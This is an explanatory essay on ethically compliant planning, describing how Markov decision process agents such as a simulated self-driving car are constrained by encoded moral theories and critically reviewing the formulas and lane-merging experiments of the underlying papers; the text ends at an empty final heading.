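# Ethically Compliant Planning Within Moral Communities: Markov Decision Process Agents Constrained by Moral Theories

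## How a moral theory becomes a constraint on a planning agent

Ethically compliant planning is a method for building autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, that pursue a task only in ways a chosen moral theory permits. A designer specifies the task and the moral theory separately, and a solver then searches for the best way to do the task among those the theory permits. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein first stated the idea in 2020 in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, a two-page paper at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Their 2021 paper *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* gave the full account, encoding three moral theories and testing them on a simulated car. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, which the three also published in 2021, extended the method to theories that must specify which others'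 welfare counts, a group philosophers call the moral community.

### The planning model

The self-driving car has to get from a home to an office across a small city. At any moment it is in some *state*, such as being at a location, or being on a particular road at a certain speed with light or heavy pedestrian traffic. In each state it can take *actions*, such as turning onto a road, accelerating to a chosen speed or cruising to the next location. A road has light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2, and the car finds out which only after turning onto it.

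A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model for problems like this. It has five parts: the set of states $S$, the set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that step, and the probability $d(s)$ of starting in state $s$. For the car, the reward is negative travel time, so quicker trips score higher. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

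A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that the car can expect from state $s$ onward, with later rewards discounted: a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, for some number $\gamma$ of at least 0 and below 1. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the agent never stops. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

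$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')],$$

which amounts to this: take the action with the best average of immediate reward plus discounted value of wherever you end up.

There are several ways to solve an MDP. The one that matters here turns it into a linear program, a problem in which a solver maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are *occupancy measures*. Each one, $\mu(s,a)$, is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, discounted in the same way as the rewards. The program is

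$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a')=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',$$

$$\mu(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s,a.$$

The first line is the total reward, found by multiplying how often the car takes each action in each state by the average reward for doing so, then summing. The published versions omit $T$ from this line, which must be a slip, since unlikely outcomes would then count as much as likely ones. The second line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Without it, the solver could assign many visits to high-reward states that the car cannot reach. The third line rules out negative visits. Once the solver has found the occupancy measures, the probability of taking $a$ in $s$ under the policy is $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the sum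 of $\mu$ over all actions in $s$.

This form is convenient because the occupancy measures describe everything the agent will do over its whole future in one list of numbers. A rule about conduct can therefore be added as one more constraint.

### Adding the moral principle

Svegliato and colleagues define an ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS) as a triple $\langle D, E, \rho\rangle$. $D$ is the decision-making model, here the MDP, which describes the task and nothing else. $E$ is the *ethical context*, the information needed to apply a moral theory, such as a list of forbidden states. The *moral principle* $\rho$ is a test that takes a whole policy and labels it moral or immoral, given that context. Context and principle together make up an *ethical framework*, which approximates one moral theory. The system's problem is then

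$$\text{maximise } V^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi).$$

A policy either satisfies the moral principle or fails it. It isn't rated higher for being more moral than the principle requires, and no amount of saved time can make up for a failure.

Because a policy follows from its occupancy measures, any moral principle can also be written as a condition on those measures. If the condition is linear, the problem remains a linear program, which ordinary methods such as the simplex algorithm can solve. If not, the designer needs nonlinear programming, which is harder. All three theories in the AAAI paper produce linear conditions. The paper mentions utilitarianism and Kantianism as theories that may require nonlinear ones.

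Obeying a principle can cost something. The authors measure the cost by comparing the best moral policy $\pi^*_\rho$ with the best policy that ignores morality, $\pi^*$, which they call amoral. The *price of morality* is the largest gap between the two value functions over all states:

$$\psi=\lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho}-V^{\pi^*}\rVert_\infty.$$

Nashed and colleagues prefer the maximum loss over states to the average because an average could hide a few states in which the loss is severe. In a small example from the ECAI paper, a robot crosses a library under duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. It takes a longer path than it otherwise would, with a loss of 12.7, or 15.2%.

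A system is *realizable* if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle, and unrealizable otherwise. If a system is unrealizable, the solver reports that the problem has no solution, and the designers have to rethink the task or the ethical context. This is arguably a good way to fail because it happens before anyone puts the machine on the road.

### Why not the reward, and why not a governor

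A designer could instead put the ethics into the reward, subtracting points whenever the car speeds past pedestrians, and leave the rest to the ordinary planner. Svegliato and colleagues object to this for two reasons. First, a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, so a designer cannot easily foresee what a penalty will do. Second, the reward has to combine time and danger in one number, although they have no common unit. If the penalty for speeding on a road equals sixty seconds of travel time, the car will keep to the limit on short streets but speed on any road long enough for speeding to save more than a minute.

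Nashed and colleagues go further and claim that systems which mix the two kinds of reward cannot guarantee compliance. This is a bit too strong, because in a finite MDP where some policy avoids violations altogether, a large enough penalty will make the best policy avoid them too. Unlike a hard constraint, though, this approach requires the designer to know how large the penalty must be, and that changes with the map.

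A constraint still involves trade-offs. When a designer caps the expected number of violations, they also implicitly set a rate of trade-off between violations and travel time, namely the minutes the car would save per additional violation if the cap were slightly looser. The designer chooses the tolerable level of violation, and the solver determines the rate. If the designer uses a penalty instead, they choose the rate first and find out afterwards how much violation results.

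The other established approach is the *ethical governor*, which dates back to work on armed robots in 2008. A governor sits between the planner and the motors and classifies each proposed action as required, permitted or prohibited as it comes up. Researchers have since used governors in elder care and to keep robots from causing physical harm. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor is myopic. It can stop a car from driving past a school at closing time, but by then the car is already on the school's street. A planner given the rule from the start would have taken a different turn three roads earlier.

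Researchers still develop run-time checks. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a subsystem that monitors and controls a machine's behaviour against social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Unlike a plan, such a check responds to what the machine actually meets. An ECAS's guarantee holds only inside its model. If the model puts the probability of heavy traffic on a road at 0.2 and the real probability is different, the guarantee does not apply to the real city.

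### Three theories as constraints

**Divine command theory** holds that an action is right or wrong according to whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. In the encoding, the ethical context is a set $F$ of forbidden states, and a policy is moral if nothing it does has any chance of leading to one:

$$\rho_F(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S,\ f\in F}\big(T(s,\pi(s),f)=0\big).$$

The large wedge means "and", taken over every state and every forbidden state. In the linear program this becomes $T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0$. If an action has a nonzero probability of reaching a forbidden state, its occupancy must be zero, so the constraint removes that pair of state and action from the problem. The bookkeeping line then extends the effect to earlier decisions, and a governor has no equivalent of this. If the rule removes every action in some state, visits to that state must be zero, so arrivals must be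 zero too, and the solver has to choose earlier actions that avoid it.

The formula does not refer to a deity and could equally represent a traffic statute. The sample code for the authors' software library, Morality.js, on the *morality* page of npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, gives a grid-world agent a divine command theory consisting of three forbidden squares, identified by number. The rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of entering a forbidden state the same as a certainty, so a robot that sometimes slips sideways, like the one in the library, could not pass beside a forbidden square.

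**Prima facie duties** come from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, that they can conflict, and that none of them always wins. The context here has three parts: a set of duties $\Delta$, a penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$, and a tolerance $\tau$. Writing $\Delta_{s'}$ for the duties that the agent neglects in state $s'$, the expected total penalty from state $s$ onward is

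$$J^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\Big[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J^\pi(s')\Big],$$

and the policy is moral if the average over starting states stays within the tolerance, $\sum_s d(s)J^\pi(s)\le\tau$.

This constraint sets a budget for the whole policy rather than deleting individual actions. Whether the car may speed on one road depends on what it plans to do on all the others, so checking actions one at a time could not enforce the constraint. The best policy may also have to choose at random. If always speeding on a given road would exceed the remaining budget, and never speeding there would leave some of it unused, the optimum is to speed there with some probability in between. Ross probably would not recognise this as weighing duties.

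There is a mismatch between the definition and the line that goes into the program. The definition adds up penalties at full weight. The occupancy version,

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau,$$

discounts them, because occupancy measures are discounted. Neglect late in a journey therefore costs less than neglect at the start, and a policy can pass the second test while failing the first. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and short trips the difference is small.

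**Virtue ethics** holds that the right action is what a virtuous person, acting in character, would do in a similar situation. The context is a set $M$ of *moral trajectories*, records of the states that an exemplar passed through and the action taken in each. Let $\alpha(s,a)$ be true if some trajectory contains action $a$ taken in state $s$. Then

$$\rho_M(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S}\alpha(s,\pi(s)).$$

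Like the divine command rule, this rule deletes state-action pairs, but it forbids every action in a state unless some exemplar took it there. Gaps in the examples therefore restrict the agent. If the exemplars drove down a road only in light traffic, the car has no permitted action there in heavy traffic, and since it cannot know in advance which it will meet, it must avoid the road entirely. The rule also checks each pair separately, not the whole journey, so the car may take its first turn from one exemplar and its second from another, and end up on a route that no virtuous driver chose.

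The printed constraint, $\mu(s,a)\le[\alpha(s,a)]$, where the bracket is 1 for true and 0 for false, also needs a small correction. It limits even permitted state-action pairs to one discounted visit. A car that stays parked at the office repeats the same action forever, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted count for that pair can approach 100. Raising the cap for permitted pairs to $1/(1-\gamma)$ would achieve what was evidently intended.

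Svegliato and colleagues present the frameworks as simplified, tractable examples that may miss much of each moral theory, and they invite others to develop richer ones.

### The driving simulations

The test city has city streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph respectively. The car can drive at low speed (10 mph under the limit), normal speed (at the limit) or high speed (10 mph over). Turning onto a road takes 5 seconds, and each 10 mph of acceleration takes 2 seconds.

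For divine command theory, the forbidden states were either the *hazardous* ones (high speed anywhere) or those plus the *inconsiderate* ones (normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic). The duties were smooth operation and careful operation. The car neglects smooth operation by driving at low speed in light traffic, and careful operation by driving at high speed anywhere or at normal speed in heavy traffic. Neglecting careful operation carried the higher penalty. For virtue ethics, *cautious* exemplars drove at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, while *proactive* ones avoided highways and crowded places such as the school and the college. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a share of the value of the best amoral policy.

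| Framework | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Divine command | Hazardous states forbidden | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine command | Inconsiderate states forbidden too | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
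| Virtue ethics | Cautious trajectories | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive trajectories | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The sizes are plausible. Slowing from 85 to 75 mph makes a stretch of highway take about 13% longer, and slowing from 35 to 25 mph makes a city street take 40% longer, so a ban on speeding should lengthen a trip by a percentage in that range, depending on the route.

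The stricter divine command setting and the cautious virtue setting have the same price on all three trips, to the second decimal. This is expected, because both leave the car with the same best option, which is to drive at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. By the definitions, the duties with a tolerance of zero would lead to the same behavior. The differences in price here therefore come from the settings rather than from the choice among the three moral theories. On task 1, where the shared price is 21.13%, the first three points of tolerance lower it by about five percentage points, and each further three lower it by about four.

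In the last row, Svegliato and colleagues report that the price rises with more moral trajectories. This contradicts their own definition, under which an extra trajectory can only add permitted pairs and so cannot raise the price. The figures would make sense if the second setting contained only trajectories that were both cautious and proactive. The car's behaviour fits this reading. On a trip from home to the office, the amoral car takes three roads, the last of them a highway, at high speed throughout, while the car under the stricter virtue setting takes five roads and no highway. On task 2, such detours nearly double the cost of the trip.

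With a tolerance of 9, the car drives the shortest route and mostly behaves like its cautious counterpart. The exception is the first road, where it chooses randomly between normal and high speed in light traffic.

### The user study

The simulations show that the solver's behavior matches the definitions. To test whether people can use the method, the authors recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each received a finished model of the city, with the office as the destination, and a moral requirement. The car could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation, and could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert implemented the requirement twice, in random order, once by editing the reward function and once by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance.

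With the duties framework, every expert produced a policy that met the requirement, used exactly the one permitted violation and was otherwise as fast as possible. With reward editing, most did not. Some of their cars were too aggressive, driving faster but committing more violations than permitted, and others were so cautious that they took longer than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 with reward editing.

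With only seven people and no reported spread for the times, the 24 and 45 minutes deserve little weight. The difference in quality is harder to attribute to luck, since one method worked for everybody. But the requirement suited that method unusually well, because "at most once in expectation" is a budget, which is exactly what the duties framework takes as input. Reward editing was at a disadvantage that skill could not fully remove. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, and a solver will normally return that one, but the best policy under a budget often requires randomness. A flat prohibition would have made the comparison closer, since a very large penalty in the reward can enforce it. The study is decent evidence that people who want to cap expected violations should specify a cap directly. It provides less evidence about other kinds of moral requirement, and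 none about how to choose them, because the experts were given theirs.

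## The moral community and the three theories that use it

A duty of careful driving can protect pedestrians even if the model doesn't represent them individually. In the driving simulations above, the designers only had to penalize driving at normal speed through heavy pedestrian traffic. But utilitarianism evaluates an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, so a utilitarian planner needs information about whose welfare to add up and how the act will affect each of them.

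The moral community consists of everything that has moral status, or *considerability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Many utilitarians grant moral status to all humans and many animals because they are sentient. Some other theories grant it only to those represented in a social contract or those capable of reasoning, and a few philosophers have argued for including inanimate things.

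Nashed and colleagues point out that every system with ethical reasoning has a moral community, even if no one has written it down. In a system based on duties, the community depends on which duties the designers choose and when those duties apply. A duty to tell the truth covers only beings that can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects passengers and other motorists but may do little for cyclists or road workers, and the designers may never notice the omission.

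### Who gets a model

The moral community is a set of agents $I$. The *moral community model* $M$ contains a pair $(S_i,V_i)$ for each member $i that the designer chooses to represent. The set $S_i$ contains the situations the member could be in, and $V_i(s_i)$ is how good situation $s_i$ is for that member. The model therefore represents members' welfare but not their moral views, and it gives them no vote on what the agent does.

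A system is *inclusive* if its ethical context models every member of the community, *selective* if it models only some of them, and *exclusive* if it models none. The divine command, duties and virtue frameworks are all exclusive.

An "inclusive" system can still leave out people it affects, because the designer decides who is in $I$. Nashed and colleagues say that the community on a road could reasonably include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency vehicles, and perhaps businesses that depend on the road. For simplicity, their own examples count only other motorists, so a system that models all of those motorists is inclusive by definition, even if it ignores cyclists.

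*Ethically Compliant Planning Within Moral Communities* argues that developers are less likely to forget people they have to represent explicitly. That is plausible, but research on fairness in predictive systems gives some reason for doubt. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) observe that most formal definitions of fairness in that field represent only the people the system makes decisions about. These definitions rarely include employers trying to fill a job or the dependents of someone eligible for parole. So a field can represent some people explicitly and still consistently leave out the same others.

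### Where the others are, and what a move does to them

Ethical contexts also differ in the information they include about members. A context is *state-aware* if it includes the situations members could be in, *value-aware* if it includes how good those situations are for them, and *transition-aware* if it includes how the agent's actions change those situations. Value-aware and transition-aware contexts are also state-aware. The most complete approach would plan for all the agents jointly, but Nashed and colleagues think this typically takes too much computation.

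The transition-aware context uses two functions for each member. The *correspondence function* $p_i(s,s_i)$ gives the probability that member $i$ is in situation $s_i$ when the agent is in state $s$. The agent may not know every member's exact situation, but its own position rules out some situations. If it is at the front of the left lane, for example, no other car can be there. The *impact function* $f_i(s,s',s_i,s'_i)$ gives the probability that the agent's move from $s$ to $s'$ will shift member $i$ from $s_i$ to $s'_i$. If the agent merges, for example, the cars behind it in its lane each move up one place.

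A member's *current expected value* is the average value of the situations that the member might be in now:

$$\hat V_i(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\,V_i(s_i).$$

If a car is equally likely to be in a place worth −3 and a place worth −5, its current expected value is −4. The *future expected value* does the same for the situation after the agent takes action $a$:

$$\check V_i^{a}(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{s'_i}f_i(s,s',s_i,s'_i)\,V_i(s'_i).$$

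From left to right, the sums run over where the member might be, where the action might take the agent, and where the member might end up as a result. Each final situation is weighted by the product of the three probabilities.

The action affects members only through the agent's next state $s'$. If the car's state does not record how hard it has just braked, the formula assigns the same effect on the driver behind to gentle braking and an emergency stop that end in the same state. The designer has to anticipate which details matter to other people and include them in the agent's state.

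The designer also fixes the value functions $V_i$ in advance. In the lane-merging example, Nashed and colleagues assume that other drivers share the agent's goal and give them the value function the agent would have if it ignored morality. The calculation therefore covers one move by the agent, then uses a fixed estimate of how each member will fare. If the agent lets one car in now and plans to let a second car in next turn, the second car's estimate does not reflect that plan.

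This simplification keeps the problem easy to solve. Whether an action harms a member too much depends only on the state and the action, so the designer can delete the actions that fail before planning starts, as with divine command theory. The constraints are therefore linear even for utilitarianism, which Svegliato and colleagues had thought might need nonlinear ones. However, the simplification also introduces some of the short-sightedness that they criticised in ethical governors. The planner still considers which actions will be available later, but it estimates harm to others only one move ahead.

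Transition-aware models could also help assign responsibility. Nashed and colleagues note that people often consider intention when judging an act, and that an investigator could inspect a system's transition model to check whether the system had full information about the possible consequences. The model would at least show which consequences its designers had included.

### Two cars at a merge

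Suppose a car with the right of way reaches a point where two lanes become one. It can ALLOW a car from the other lane to go first, or CONTINUE and merge first. Two other cars make up the moral community, and each currently has an expected value of −4. The numbers are invented, and higher values are better.

| Action | Car 1 afterwards | Car 2 afterwards | Sum | Largest loss to either car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
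| ALLOW | −1 | −5 | −6 | 1 |
| CONTINUE | −4.4 | −4.2 | −8.6 | 0.4 |

ALLOW helps car 1 a lot and harms car 2 somewhat, while CONTINUE leaves both slightly worse off. Nashed and colleagues encode three moral theories that could decide between these actions. They acknowledge that these encodings are simplified too, but some leave out much more of the original theory than others.

### Act utilitarianism

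Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. The encoding allows some slack:

$$\rho_U(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S}\Big[\sum_{i\in M}\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in A}\sum_{i\in M}\check V_i^{a}(s)-\tau\Big].$$

In every state, the policy must pick an action whose total for the members is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best available total. With a tolerance of 1, only ALLOW passes, because CONTINUE falls short by 2.6. Once the tolerance reaches 2.6, both pass and the car can take whichever suits its own task. The tolerance is how much of other people's welfare the agent may give up on each move for the sake of its task. At least one action always passes, since the best action has no shortfall.

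Of the three formulas, the utilitarian one is the closest to its theory, but in the lane-merging domain it oddly leaves out the agent's own passengers, because the moral community consists only of the other vehicles. The passengers' travel time matters only when the car chooses among actions the moral test already permits. A utilitarian would count them like anyone else. Suppose CONTINUE gets the passengers through at once, for a value of 0, and ALLOW leaves them at −3. With the passengers included, the totals become −9 for ALLOW and −8.6 for CONTINUE, so CONTINUE is the better act. Without them, a car with zero tolerance would keep its passengers waiting indefinitely to save other drivers a few seconds. The definitions don't require this exclusion, and a designer could add the passengers to the moral community.

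*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach but also counts the agent. It too assumes that others follow fixed policies and have known or guessed value functions, but it adds those values to the agent's reward, with a "caring coefficient" for each person. In one example, an agent and a man called Bob want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. When the agent gives Alice the same weight as itself, it walks around the garden. When it gives her ten times that weight, it gives up 50 to build a fence, and Bob has to take the long way too. The act utilitarian formula has no such coefficients because utilitarianism gives everyone equal weight.

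### The Golden Rule

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. The encoding is

$$\rho_G(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S}\bigwedge_{i\in M}\Big[\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\Big].$$

No member may lose more than the tolerance $\tau$ from any single action. With a tolerance of 0.5, the rule permits only CONTINUE, because car 2 loses 1 point under ALLOW and car 1's gain of 3 cannot make up for it. If the tolerance is below 0.4, neither action is permitted. By the definition, one state with no permitted action makes the whole system unrealizable, even if the car would never reach that state. The solver's version only requires that the car never visit such a state.

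The formula does not include what the agent would want for itself. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, distinguishes three versions of the rule. In the first, an agent asks whether it would accept the action if someone else did it to them. This is quick to check, but as Kant objected, a judge who would hate to go to prison could then never send anyone there. The second version uses the preferences of the people affected. It takes only a little more computation but far more knowledge, since the agent has to know how its actions affect everyone's preferences. In the third, people apply the rule to their general behaviour as they would want others to apply it to theirs. A judge might then reason that he would want judges to sentence fairly, even when he is the one on trial.

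The formula is nearest to Stenseke's second version, because it uses each member's own value function. In the lane-merging example, though, the designers copy the agent's values to all the other drivers, so the first two versions give nearly the same result. Copying values this way is reasonable enough when everyone wants to get through a merge, but it would work poorly for a household robot looking after people with different tastes.

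The encoding also limits harm without requiring help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* distinguishes the familiar rule from a "silver rule" of doing nothing to others that one would not want done to oneself, and the formula is closer to the silver rule. In the example, no tolerance value makes ALLOW compulsory, even though most drivers stuck in a closing lane would want someone to let them in.

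A more serious problem is that the formula's measure of loss leaves out the reward, positive or negative, that a member receives during the move itself. In the lane-merging domain, a car receives a reward of −1 for every turn it waits. Ignoring discounting, a car with a value of −4 that advances as expected should have a value of −3 one turn later, because it has one fewer turn left to wait. If the agent holds it up, the car receives another −1 and its value is still −4. It is now a turn worse off, but the formula records no loss. Even with a tolerance of zero, the agent could repeat this every turn and block the car forever. To fix this, the future value would have to include the member's reward for the current step, but the moral community model does not contain that reward.

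The tolerance also applies to each move separately. With a tolerance of 0.5, ten moves could each take 0.5 from the same driver, for a total of 5, and all ten would pass. One of the formulas that Alamdari and colleagues use would detect this cumulative loss, because it compares each person's value at the end of the agent's task with their value at the start, and counts losses but not gains. However, a large enough reward for the agent can still outweigh the loss.

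Finally, the losses are averages over possible outcomes. Car 1's loss of 0.4 under CONTINUE could be a slight but certain delay, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss of 40. The Golden Rule encoding treats these the same, but few people would if the larger loss were a crash.

### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. In the encoding, an agent's circumstances are the values of its *state factors*, the separate variables that make up a state, such as its lane, its place in the queue and whether it is moving. The designer puts some of these factors behind the veil. An agent's state $s$ and a member's state $s_i$ then match, written $s\sim s_i$, if they agree on every factor that is not veiled. The principle is

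$$\rho_V(\pi)=\bigwedge_{i\in M}\bigwedge_{s\in S}\bigwedge_{s_i\in S_i}\Big[s\sim s_i\ \Rightarrow\ |V^{\pi}(s)-V_i(s_i)|\le\tau\Big].$$

Whenever the states match, the agent's own value under its policy must be within $\tau$ of the member's value. This uses no correspondence or impact functions, so the context is state-aware and value-aware but not transition-aware. However, every factor that describes a member must also describe the agent, so a designer would have to describe a pedestrian at the kerb in the same terms as a car.

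Suppose any other driver has a value of −1 at the front of the open lane and −4 at the front of the closing lane. If the designer veils the lane, the agent's state at the front of either lane matches both of these states. Its own value must then be within the tolerance $\tau$ of both −1 and −4, which is impossible if $\tau$ is below 1.5.

With a tolerance of 2, the agent's value has to be between −3 and −2 in either lane. In the open lane, where it could have −1, the agent can comply by making itself worse off. It could do this by letting someone in, but also by pulling over for a turn when nobody benefits, because the members' values in the formula are fixed and only the agent's can change. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In the closing lane, the agent has to do better than −4, and it may have no way to. If so,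 no policy passes until the tolerance reaches 3, when the policy that ignores morality also passes.

This encoding has little in common with Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind his veil choose principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and system of property, rather than individual actions. He thought they would choose principles that permit economic inequality, provided it benefits the least advantaged as much as possible. His veil is also "thick", hiding every particular fact about people, including what they want, whereas the encoding hides only listed factors and makes full use of everyone's values.

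In that respect it resembles the "thin" veil that some utilitarians prefer, behind which a person knows what everybody wants but not which of them they are. But this veil does not lead to near-equality either. In the earlier example, someone with an equal chance of being in either car would choose ALLOW, because its average is −3 and the average under CONTINUE is −4.3. Someone who cared only about the worst-off car would choose CONTINUE, since −4.4 is better than −5. This second standard is called *maximin*. Alamdari and colleagues mention it as the "Rawlsian" way to measure social welfare, and it would make a better encoding than near-equality.

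At a merge, it would be more faithful to the veil of ignorance to use it to choose the rule of the road. Drivers who did not know which lane they would be in could compare two rules. Giving one lane priority has values of −1 and −4 for the two drivers, while taking turns has values of perhaps −2 and −3. Both rules average −2.5, but the worse-off driver does better under taking turns, with −3 instead of −4. A car could then follow the rule the drivers chose.

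### Comparing one member's welfare with another's

This arithmetic assumes that a unit of value is the same size for every member. If car 2's values were in units a fifth the size, its numbers would be five times as large. The totals would then be −26 for ALLOW and −25.4 for CONTINUE, so act utilitarianism with zero tolerance would switch from ALLOW to CONTINUE even though nothing on the road had changed.

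Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes between comparing *differences* in welfare and comparing *levels* of welfare. Adding up welfare requires comparable differences, so that a gain of 1 means as much for one person as for another, but each person's zero can be set anywhere. Maximin requires comparable levels, because it has to identify who is worst off. By the same reasoning, the Golden Rule encoding requires comparable differences, since it applies the same tolerance to every member's loss. The veil also requires comparable levels, because it compares the agent's value directly with a member's.

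Nashed and colleagues recognise that members' value functions may have different scales. They propose normalising the functions and replacing the additive tolerance with a proportional one between 0 and 1, so that the limit depends on each member's own scale. They don't specify a normalisation method, and the choice matters. A common method sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. If one driver's model includes a crash worth −1000 and another's leaves crashes out, the first driver's ordinary delays count for almost nothing after normalisation.

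Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, examine several such methods and tentatively favour one that gives everyone's values the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, because it best gives each person an equal say. At a merge, though, an equal say may be the wrong aim. If a commuter is running late and the next car is taking someone to hospital, the patient has more at stake, and normalisation removes that difference. A designer who wants to keep the difference has to judge how many minutes of the commuter's time are worth one of the patient's.

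## What the lane-merging experiments found

Nashed and colleagues tested the three principles in a simulation of two lanes narrowing to one, as at roadworks. A car's state has five factors: whether it is moving, its lane, its place in the queue, and the number of cars yet to merge from each of the two lanes. As in the earlier example, a car with the right of way chooses between ALLOW and CONTINUE. Every car receives a reward of −1 per time step until it reaches the single lane, so its value is roughly the negative of its expected wait. The transition probabilities favour one lane over the other, and moving lanes over stationary ones.

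The experiments comparing behaviour used two positions per lane, which gives each car 73 possible states. The paper treats this as enough because longer queues involve the same decisions. The experiments measuring computing time used up to seven positions per lane, for a total of 14 cars with over 1,700 states each. The moral community consists of the other vehicles within a certain distance. A car that ignores morality always continues.

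### How tolerance changes behaviour

The table gives the tolerances that lead to each kind of policy. "Mixed" means the car allows in some states and continues in others.

| Principle | No solution | Always ALLOW | Mixed | Always CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | From 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | From 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | Below 0.50 | – | – | From 0.50 |
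| Veil over lane | Below 1.69 | – | – | From 1.69 |
| Veil over movement | Below 1.50 | – | – | From 1.50 |
| Veil over lane and movement | Below 1.78 | – | – | From 1.78 |

Act utilitarianism always has a solution, because the action with the highest total passes at any tolerance. It also produces the widest variety of policies as the tolerance changes, which the authors think makes it useful for exploring a problem's trade-offs. But they warn that a solution may be unfit for use, because the principle doesn't limit how much of its task the agent gives up.

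Much of the utilitarian car's preference for giving way (ALLOW) probably comes from leaving its own wait out of the sum. Suppose four cars are waiting and one gets through per time step. Their waits are 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, a total of 10 whatever the order. If the agent goes first, the other three wait a total of 9 steps, and if it goes last, they wait 6. Giving way therefore lowers the sum only when the agent's own wait is excluded. In the simulation, moving lanes have an advantage, so including the agent's wait would not produce an exact tie.

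The Golden Rule permits CONTINUE everywhere once the tolerance reaches 0.48, while act utilitarianism requires 3.80. Part of the difference is that the Golden Rule applies to each car's loss separately, while act utilitarianism adds up the effects on four cars. But if no car loses more than 0.48 when the agent continues, four cars lose at most 1.92 in total, so at least 1.88 of the 3.80 must be benefits that ALLOW would have brought. Act utilitarianism counts those benefits against CONTINUE, and the Golden Rule encoding omits them. The 0.48 is also low because the Golden Rule formula leaves out the −1 that each waiting car receives during the move. Including it would raise the threshold to about 1.5.

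In the version with added accident risk, some states carry an extra chance of causing a crash. Below a tolerance of 0.50, at least one state has no action that keeps the expected harm to every car within the limit, so the solver returns no policy. Nashed and colleagues count this as a benefit because it gives developers a reason to stop and reconsider their technical approach and whether an autonomous system belongs on that road at all. Under act utilitarianism, the solver would still return a policy, because the least dangerous action is always allowed, and developers would get no indication that this action was too dangerous.

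The benefit depends on what the developers do next. If they raise the tolerance from 0.49 to 0.50, they go directly from no policy to the policy that ignores morality. The three versions of the veil have the same gap. In these cases, no tolerance setting produces a compromise.

"Ethically Compliant Planning Within Moral Communities" also favors the Golden Rule because designers can build its community model piece by piece. Adding a model of a cyclist adds new limits without changing those for other road users. Act utilitarianism combines all the values into one total, so a badly scaled model of the cyclist could change how the agent treats everyone else.

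### Replacing the models of other drivers with guesses

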